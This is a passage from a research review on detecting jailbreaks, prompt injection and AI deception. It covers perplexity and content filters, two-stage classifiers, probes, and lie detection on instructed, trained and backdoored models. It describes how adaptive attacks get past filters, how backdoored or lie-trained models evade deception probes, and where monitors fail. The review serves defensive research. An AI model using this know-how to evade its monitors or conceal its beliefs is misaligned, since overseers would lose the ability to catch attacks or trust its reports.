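The percentages for Beam Search may come from very few strings, since 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16. Computing perplexity over windows of 20 tokens raised detection to 81% with no false positives, and to 90.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. No window would help much with the readable instructions. Their danger depends on who wrote them, and a sentence that asks to send a document to a certain address is equally probable whether the user or an attacker wrote it.

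The low false positive rate also applies only to emails like those in the test. Google DeepMind expects many more false alarms on code, links and mathematics, which have high perplexity even when harmless. It also doubts that one threshold and window size would suit every topic.

A later test on Gemini 2.0 checked whether the attacks still worked. It used a calendar entry instead of an email, and again set the perplexity threshold at a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives the success rate of each method's best string. "Adapted" means that the search ran against Gemini with the defence in place. The last two columns give results for a classifier that ignores the retrieved text and judges whether Gemini's next action is plausible given the user's request.

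| Attack | No defence | Perplexity | Perplexity, adapted | Action check | Action check, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Google DeepMind expected the perplexity filter to help only against Beam Search, yet the best Beam Search string got past it almost every time. A filter can detect three-quarters of an attacker's strings and still fail if one of the others works well, because the attacker can send that one to everybody.

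Adapting the attack made it less successful in two of the three cases. Google DeepMind suggests that a defended model can give the search poor feedback, which leads it to weaker strings. This should not reassure operators much, because an attacker can always use the strings found without the defence.

The action check did much better because it looks at what the attack needs Gemini to do. A request to summarise a calendar entry gives Gemini no reason to add a passport number to an entry. The check would probably miss an attack whose goal resembles the user's own, such as forwarding work emails to a slightly different address. Google DeepMind did not measure how often the check blocks legitimate actions.

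### Filters that read the content

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six filters on the user's prompt and all but GradSafe on the model's answer too. The researchers merged five public collections into 417 distinct harmful requests and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. The harmless requests are therefore all hard negatives, which most tests of perplexity filters lacked. The table gives results for the requests in plain form.

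| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

The paper's charts imply somewhat different false positive rates, such as 10% for LlamaGuard and 2% for GradSafe, so small differences between filters mean little. The contrast between LlamaGuard and perplexity filtering is still clear. Jain and colleagues' windowed perplexity filter flagged 8.9% of everyday instructions and, by design, none of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench. LlamaGuard had a similar false positive rate on much harder prompts and caught nearly all the harmful ones.

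The content filters also recognised most jailbreaks. Xin and colleagues tried nine kinds of attack on Mistral-7B and measured the share of attempts that neither the prompt check nor the answer check flagged. This share ranged from 0% to 26% across attacks for LlamaGuard and was at most 5% for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model they used as a filter. The perplexity filter in *SoK* had let through every prompt from eight of that paper's nine attacks.

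Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak technique they tested. PromptGuard's detections are weak evidence for this because it also flagged every harmless request, but the results for o3 support the conclusion without them. An attacker can also adapt to a content filter. When TAP had to get its answers past OpenAI's moderation service, its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, and the average number of search steps rose from about two to 3.4. With no filter, it succeeded 97.6% of the time.

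### Sensitive words and paraphrases

Content filters also respond to wording, but more to what the words are associated with than to how probable they are. In Xin and colleagues' test, they wrongly flagged harmless requests, including a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, a poem about the Holocaust and a discussion of common methods of suicide. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that the widely used safety datasets AdvBench and HarmBench rely too heavily on such obvious trigger words, which real attackers tend to avoid. Good results on these datasets may therefore overstate how well a safeguard recognises harmful intent.

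Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (ICML 2026) measured how much the wording of harmless prompts affects five classifiers: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. The test set consisted of paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from XSTest and a similar collection. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases.

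The audit treats each classifier as a statistical test. If a classifier's scores depended only on meaning, a prompt would be no more likely than any of its paraphrases to score highest. With 19 paraphrases, for example, the original would score highest about one time in 20. The ranks differed clearly from this pattern for all five classifiers, so their scores depended on how the user phrased a harmless question.

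Punjabi then used the paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt. With these thresholds, false positive rates were 11–23%. The lowest default rate was 5%, so the new thresholds must have raised the rate in at least one case. They also cut detection on JailbreakBench from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 detected 42% of the attacks, while the other four classifiers detected only 10–14%, about the same as the share of harmless prompts they flagged.

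Part of that loss may come from the method. Paraphrases of a harmful request are also harmful, so the original doesn't stand out when a classifier gives them all high scores. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the classifiers than their default false positive rates are. Those rates are a serious problem, but they were measured on prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones, and they should be much lower on everyday traffic.

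### False alarms among a million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of which are attacks, and its filter has a false positive rate of 9%, about the average for Jain and colleagues' windowed filter. The filter would flag 89,910 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Even if it also flagged every attack, only 1,000 of the 90,910 flagged requests, or about 1.1%, would be attacks. If the service blocked every flagged request, it would block about 90 harmless requests for each attack.

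The outcome changes if an alarm triggers a second check instead of a block. The table uses LlamaGuard's rates from Xin and colleagues' test (96% detection and 6% false positives) and assumes that the same rates hold for the flagged requests.

| Arrangement | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter alone, catching every attack | 1,000 | 89,910 | 1.1% |
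| LlamaGuard alone, on every request | 960 | 59,940 | 1.6% |
| LlamaGuard, only on requests the filter flags | 960 | 5,395 | 15% |
| The same, if the filter catches no attacks | 0 | 5,395 | 0% |

Combining the two checks removes 94% of the filter's false alarms but lets 40 more attacks through. The real figure could be better, because LlamaGuard's 6% false-alarm rate comes from hard negatives. If LlamaGuard wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless requests that reached it, the combined system would block 899 harmless requests, and about 52% of its blocks would be correct. The figure could also be worse if the filter passed on mainly code and foreign-language text and LlamaGuard tended to misclassify them too.

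Using a slow, expensive classifier only as a second check also makes it affordable. In Xin and colleagues' measurements, o3 took about seven seconds and cost just under one cent per case. At that price, checking all million requests would cost about $9,600, while checking only the 90,910 flagged ones would cost about $870. Their cases were attacks spread over several turns, so ordinary requests might cost less to check.

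However, the second check never runs on an attack that the filter misses. The last row of the table represents the public jailbreaks in *Breaking the Assumptions*, where the perplexity detector flagged nothing. LlamaGuard alone would have stopped most attacks at the assumed rate, but it stops none when the filter runs first. Using CPD Online as a gate carries the same risk for plain harmful requests. An operator could avoid this by running the content classifier on all traffic and treating high perplexity as another reason to look closer, but this would give up most of the savings.

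### Safeguards that developers describe

NVIDIA's library still offers perplexity checks, but they are off until an operator enables them. It also offers a trained classifier that works on embeddings. The perplexity checks run a separate copy of GPT-2, and they took about two seconds per prompt on a CPU and a tenth of a second on a GPU. If the detector is unavailable, the library lets the request through without notifying the caller.

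Anthropic's approach is closer to the second check in the calculation above. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that protects Claude against jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads the hidden states from Claude's layers and scores every exchange while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

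final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Positive scores indicate harm. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the weighted scores are 1.1 and −1.8, which add up to −0.7. The final score therefore does not indicate harm, although the probe's score did. Both the probe and the classifier were trained on examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and neither score measures perplexity or entropy.

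Cunningham and colleagues tried the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. Refusing everything the probe passed on would have produced about 110 times as many refusals. Some of the requests flagged for refusal may have been real attacks, so the share of harmless requests refused was probably lower than 0.05%.

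The paper compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. The paper's own later version of the 2025 system refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for less of the improvement than that comparison suggests. The new design reduces computation more, to 3.5% of what the later version needs. Its probe and classifier also complement each other, because their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did.

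Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 jailbreak attempts. They found one attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and none that got it to answer all eight. This is much stronger evidence than a test on old prompts, because the testers could keep adjusting their attempts. But the test covered only one group of topics, and a system for every kind of harm would have a harder task.

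According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, starting with a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns a high-risk topic such as biology. This check does not depend on how surprising the wording is. It flags legitimate biologists as well as attackers, and the second stage has to tell them apart.

Google DeepMind's research on Gemini does use uncertainty, but of a different kind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, study probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. In one design, the probe decides the clear cases and a language model decides the rest:

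- score at or below a lower threshold: treat the request as harmless
- score between the thresholds: ask the language model
- score at or above an upper threshold: treat the request as an attack

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for instance, a request that scores 0.05 goes through, one that scores 0.95 counts as an attack, and one that scores 0.5 is sent to the language model. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

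The uncertainty here is about whether the request is an attack, which is what the operator wants to know, rather than how predictable the words are. But it is useful only if the probe's confident scores are usually right. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the detector. An attack that gets a confidently low score, such as 0.05, is never sent to the language model.

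## Evidence on deception and confident falsehoods

A model can mislead someone whose request is harmless. It may make up a fact it lacks, repeat something false it learned in training, or lie by stating something it represents internally as false. Uncertainty measures detect many made-up answers, but there isn't the same reason to expect them to detect learned falsehoods or lies. When researchers tell models to lie, token entropy rises in some models and falls in others.

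### Made-up answers, learned errors and lies

Suppose we ask several models for the capital of Australia ten times each. A model that lacks the fact might answer Canberra five times, Sydney three times and Melbourne twice, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.03 nats. A model that had learned from bad data that the capital is Sydney would answer Sydney all ten times, which gives an entropy of zero. So would a model trained to answer Sydney while still representing Canberra as the right answer.

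However, a model's uncertainty can be above zero when it lies. A model told to answer falsely, but not told which falsehood to give, has more answers to choose from than an honest one. Asked for the capital of Australia, for example, it could name any city other than Canberra. Lying could therefore raise or lower uncertainty, depending on how many false answers the model can choose from and how strongly it has been trained to give a particular one.

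Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy, published in *Nature* in 2024, to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. They did not aim to detect common misconceptions learned from training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The tests counted every kind of error, including consistent ones that the method can't detect, so it probably detects confabulations better than 0.790 suggests. But the average also depends on how many of the errors were arbitrary. In Liu's tests, semantic entropy did no better than guessing on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions.

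### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model can give a confident wrong answer even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They asked each question six times in a plain format and treated the answer as known only if all six replies were correct. They then added an introduction before the question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the questions that the model now got wrong.

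The study measured certainty in these errors in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second most likely one, and semantic entropy. The threshold for "certain" was the value that best separated correct answers from errors, and between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make its errors more confident. About 20% of the original Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

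No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, so some confident errors would appear by chance. The better evidence is that the same questions produced them under different introductions more often than chance would predict. For Llama on trivia questions, the confident errors under two introductions overlapped by 27% (errors in both sets as a share of errors in either), compared with 3.6% for random sets of errors of the same size.

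*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), used more ordinary introductions. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. With realistic introductions, three models got about 4–11% of the questions they knew the answers to wrong, and 9–43% of those errors were confident. Multiplying these figures suggests that a model makes confident errors on at most about 5% of the questions it otherwise answers reliably.

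The follow-up also tested whether the model had the answers to the questions labelled "known". The researchers altered the model's hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers, which can only help if the model has the fact. This corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions and 5–7% on unknown ones. The difference supports the distinction, though most errors on known questions remained. *HACK* describes the confident errors as a mismatch between knowledge and output. These errors need not be lies, because an introduction that happens to favour a wrong association would also produce them.

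Methods that make a model decline to answer when it is uncertain performed well on errors in general but much worse on confident errors. That drop was almost guaranteed, since the researchers selected those errors for their high certainty. But a probe on the hidden states lost little accuracy on them, so the hidden states evidently contained signs of error that the certainty scores missed.

### Token entropy in deceptive answers

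Few studies have compared token-level uncertainty in honest and deceptive answers. In the most direct comparison, *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested three open models under several instructions. One set of prompts contained 100 ethically charged scenarios with two options each. Under a neutral instruction, the models gave almost no deceptive answers. When told to state a factually incorrect answer plainly, they gave deceptive answers 89–99% of the time, as classified by another model that read their reasoning and answers.

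| Model | Entropy, neutral instruction | Entropy, told to answer falsely | Average token probability, neutral | Average token probability, told to answer falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Qwen's entropy fell when it answered falsely, GPT-OSS's rose, and GLM's hardly changed. A rule that flagged high entropy would therefore tend to flag Qwen's truthful answers instead of its false ones. Asad and colleagues conclude that the direction of the change depends on the model and that entropy is not a signature of deception shared across models.

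These averages cover the whole response, including the reasoning and the model's ratings of its own confidence, so they could hide a change in the false statement. If 20 of 500 tokens state the falsehood and each has one extra nat of entropy, the average rises by 0.04 nats, which is as large as the whole change in GLM. Responses were also longer under the instruction to answer falsely, and reasoning about which falsehood to choose may have a different entropy from reasoning about the truth.

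Falsehoods that a model is instructed to produce are also an easy case, because the operator already knows about them. Asad and colleagues therefore used two benchmarks that put a model under pressure without asking for a false answer. DeceptionBench gives the model conflicting incentives in fields such as healthcare and economics, and MASK tests whether it will contradict facts it otherwise states correctly or write disinformation. The table gives the AUROC for separating deceptive responses from the rest. "Stated belief" is the model's own rating of how likely its answer is to be correct.

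| Model and benchmark | Low token probability | Low stated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.603 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.608 | 0.864 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.522 | 0.716 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.737 | 0.825 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, DeceptionBench | 0.754 | 0.600 |

Token probability carries some information in most of these tests, but on Qwen and GLM it is a much weaker guide than asking the model. On GPT-OSS, token probability is the better guide, but the figures are imprecise because the model gave at most 33 deceptive responses that could be scored.

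A detector's results may also depend on when it measures uncertainty. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) interrupted models at the end of each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Deceptive answers first appeared later than honest ones and took longer to settle. But the models reached a decision long before they finished reasoning, so any hesitation about deceiving might be visible halfway through and gone by the final answer.

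### Asking a model how sure it is

A model's stated confidence depends on what it is asked to rate. Asad and colleagues had each model rate how likely its answer was to be correct (belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (commitment). When the models were instructed to give false answers, average belief was between 0.05 and 0.12, close to the lowest possible rating of 0.05, while average commitment was usually much higher.

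Instructing Qwen to express maximum certainty in a false answer raised its average commitment further, from 0.44 to 0.85, but its belief stayed below 0.08. Commitment is also closer than belief to what a user notices. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive responses to the same prompt, readers said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

A model might report low belief in an answer because it was instructed to answer falsely. To test this, Asad and colleagues gave the finished answers back to the models in a new conversation without the original instruction. Qwen and GLM gave average belief ratings of 0.16–0.56 to deceptive answers that nobody had asked for, compared with 0.77–0.81 for the other answers. So the ratings don't depend entirely on the instruction, although the model could still judge the answer from its text.

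This method requires a model to give a false answer and then rate it honestly. That may be a reasonable expectation for a model responding to pressure in a single prompt, but a model trained to conceal something could also misreport its belief. An attacker who can edit the prompt may also be able to change the rating.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily small changes to a prompt affect stated confidence. Their main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on medical questions, questions that invite misconceptions and questions that need multi-step reasoning. The attacks replaced words, introduced typos or added a reusable string of words to lower the stated confidence. They reduced average confidence by up to 30%.

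Most of the drops were much smaller. An attack that substituted synonyms lowered confidence by an average of 5.8 percentage points, and one that also swapped and removed words lowered it by 7.6. The size of the drop depended heavily on how the model was asked for its confidence. Under the synonym attack, GPT-3.5's confidence on one set of questions fell only from 94.7% to 94.4% when it stated its answer and confidence directly. Llama's fell from 83.6% to 66.2% on another set when it rated each step of its reasoning.

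On average, the synonym attack also changed 22% of the answers that the model had originally got right, and the broader attack changed 42%. Confidence fell by only 6 to 8 points on average, which is a weak warning given how many answers changed. Obadinma and Zhu found that most of the defences they tried were ineffective or counterproductive.

These attacks would mainly cause false alarms for an operator who treats low confidence as a warning sign. Someone trying to hide a deceptive answer would need to raise the confidence rating instead. The instruction to express maximum certainty raised the rating for commitment (how well the model could defend the answer) but not for belief (whether the answer is true), so a detector should use the belief rating.

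### Falsehoods that come from training

Asad and colleagues also tested models with a backdoor, which had been trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger. The triggers were a woman's name, an informal greeting or a time in the morning. Six combinations of model and trigger worked well enough to analyse, and they produced 877 false answers.

The models gave these false answers average belief ratings of 0.45–0.87, far above the ratings for instructed falsehoods. Token probability now separated false answers from correct answers to prompts without a trigger fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.70–0.98 in five of the six combinations, often higher than that of stated belief. For Qwen2.5-72B with the woman's name as the trigger, token probability scored 0.45 and stated belief 0.53, so neither was much better than guessing.

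The five successes may have occurred because the training only partly worked. A model that still answers some triggered prompts correctly may be uncertain about the others. Consistent with this, the combination that no measure could detect gave false answers to 94% of the triggered questions. But a Llama backdoor worked on 96.5% of its triggered questions and still had an AUROC of 0.84, so a model can reliably give false answers without always being confident in them.

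It is also doubtful whether backdoored answers count as lies. Asad and colleagues write that the models with high belief ratings behave as though they believe the false answer, and the model that judged deception flagged only 11–25% of the false answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) raise the same problem for the wider field in *Did you lie?*, which defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of those models believed their false statements to be false, so a detector that finds no lie may be right.

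Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models whose written reasoning shows the hidden belief. One kind reasons that the user is female and uses this when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately makes mistakes on mathematics questions in English. For comparison, the researchers used 64 prompts to tell 31 ordinary models to lie about trivia they knew.

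They tested three detectors that use a model's hidden states or probabilities:

- The Apollo probe, a method published in 2025 by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reads the hidden states during the answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the hidden state at the point where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects after the answer and compares the log probabilities of "yes" and "no".

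Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The table compares the trained models with the models they were built from, which had been told to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
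| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The unrelated-questions classifier comes closest to an uncertainty measure, but it learns from the direction of each answer as well as its strength. A strong "yes" and an equally strong "no" have the same entropy but opposite values in this classifier. Its score of 0.93 on instructed lies is therefore not evidence that lying makes a model uncertain.

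The probes' AUROC fell less than their balanced accuracy, so part of the problem is where the thresholds were set. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses. On the trained models, the Apollo probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer in about three-quarters of pairs, but its threshold was poorly placed to separate them.

Training may not explain all of the decline. When the researchers told an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier scored 0.50 and 0.51, about as badly as on the trained versions. Those two detectors apparently fail on this kind of secret whether the model was trained or told to keep it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the model that was told to, so its decline on the trained versions is better evidence that trained lies are harder to detect.

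A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. This method had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues verified each belief by looking for it in the model's written reasoning and removed responses that showed no clear sign of it. A model that kept its belief out of its written reasoning would be a harder test.

Earlier results for deception probes also warrant caution. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered detection on a role-play test from 96% to 73.2%. If one response in a thousand were a lie, about 7% of the responses flagged by the corrected probe would be lies.

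The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier both had near-chance accuracy in many settings on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of instructed and trained lies, but some of the collection's labels are doubtful. In one part, models answer hazardous-knowledge questions under pressure not to help, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model had answered correctly elsewhere. When Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answers marked as correct, it disagreed with 34% of those in the responses labelled as lies.

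Asking a model about its own response can help detect falsehoods it was trained to tell. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies models that were censored before anyone designed a lie-detection test around them. Asking the same model to classify its own response was a strong baseline, and probes were an alternative that required less compute. However, some models' reports about themselves are unreliable. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B claimed to have hidden behaviours it did not have on 17.5–20% of the questions about them, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

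### Invented content in jailbroken answers

Confabulation also affects how dangerous a successful jailbreak is, because a model that stops refusing may produce instructions that look harmful but don't work. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* that many of the jailbreaks identified by current evaluations may be hallucinations of this kind. They propose a benchmark, BabyBLUE, which adds checks on whether an answer contains usable malicious instructions.

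Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, tested directly, without jailbreaks, whether models had dangerous knowledge and could plan harmful tasks. They found that jailbreak success rates did not match the models' knowledge. They also found that language models used as judges tend to rely on toxic language when deciding whether an answer is harmful. A judge with no more knowledge of the subject than the jailbroken model can therefore rate an answer as harmful because it imitates the tone of dangerous instructions.

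Uncertainty measures could be useful here for detecting invented claims, as they were designed to do. Farquhar and colleagues extended semantic entropy to long answers by splitting GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and measured whether these agreed with one another and with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. If the details of a jailbroken answer changed each time the model was asked, many would probably be invented.

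An operator concerned with real-world harm would then worry more about consistent answers than inconsistent ones. SENTRY does the opposite by flagging answers with high surprisal. Invented details could account for some of the extra entropy that Shen and colleagues found in harmful answers, though those answers were also longer and more varied, which would raise entropy too. Vicuna was confident in its jailbroken answers, but the measurements covered only the first few tokens, so they don't show whether the answers were accurate.

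The biography method would be complicated to apply to harmful answers because the follow-up questions would themselves be harmful requests. A safety-trained model might refuse all of them if they were asked without the jailbreak, and those uniform refusals would make an invented claim look well established. Researchers would need either to keep the jailbreak in place for the follow-up questions or to remove refusals before calculating the score. Experts would then need to check the claims.

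Even a reliable result would measure the accuracy of the answer, not the danger of the request. A model's answers to a question about an obscure protein can vary as much as its answers to a request for a weapon, and it can be equally and justifiably confident when answering a cooking question and a dangerous one. Accuracy is also an incomplete guide to harm, because false instructions can injure the person who follows them, and a threatening letter can cause harm without containing any facts.
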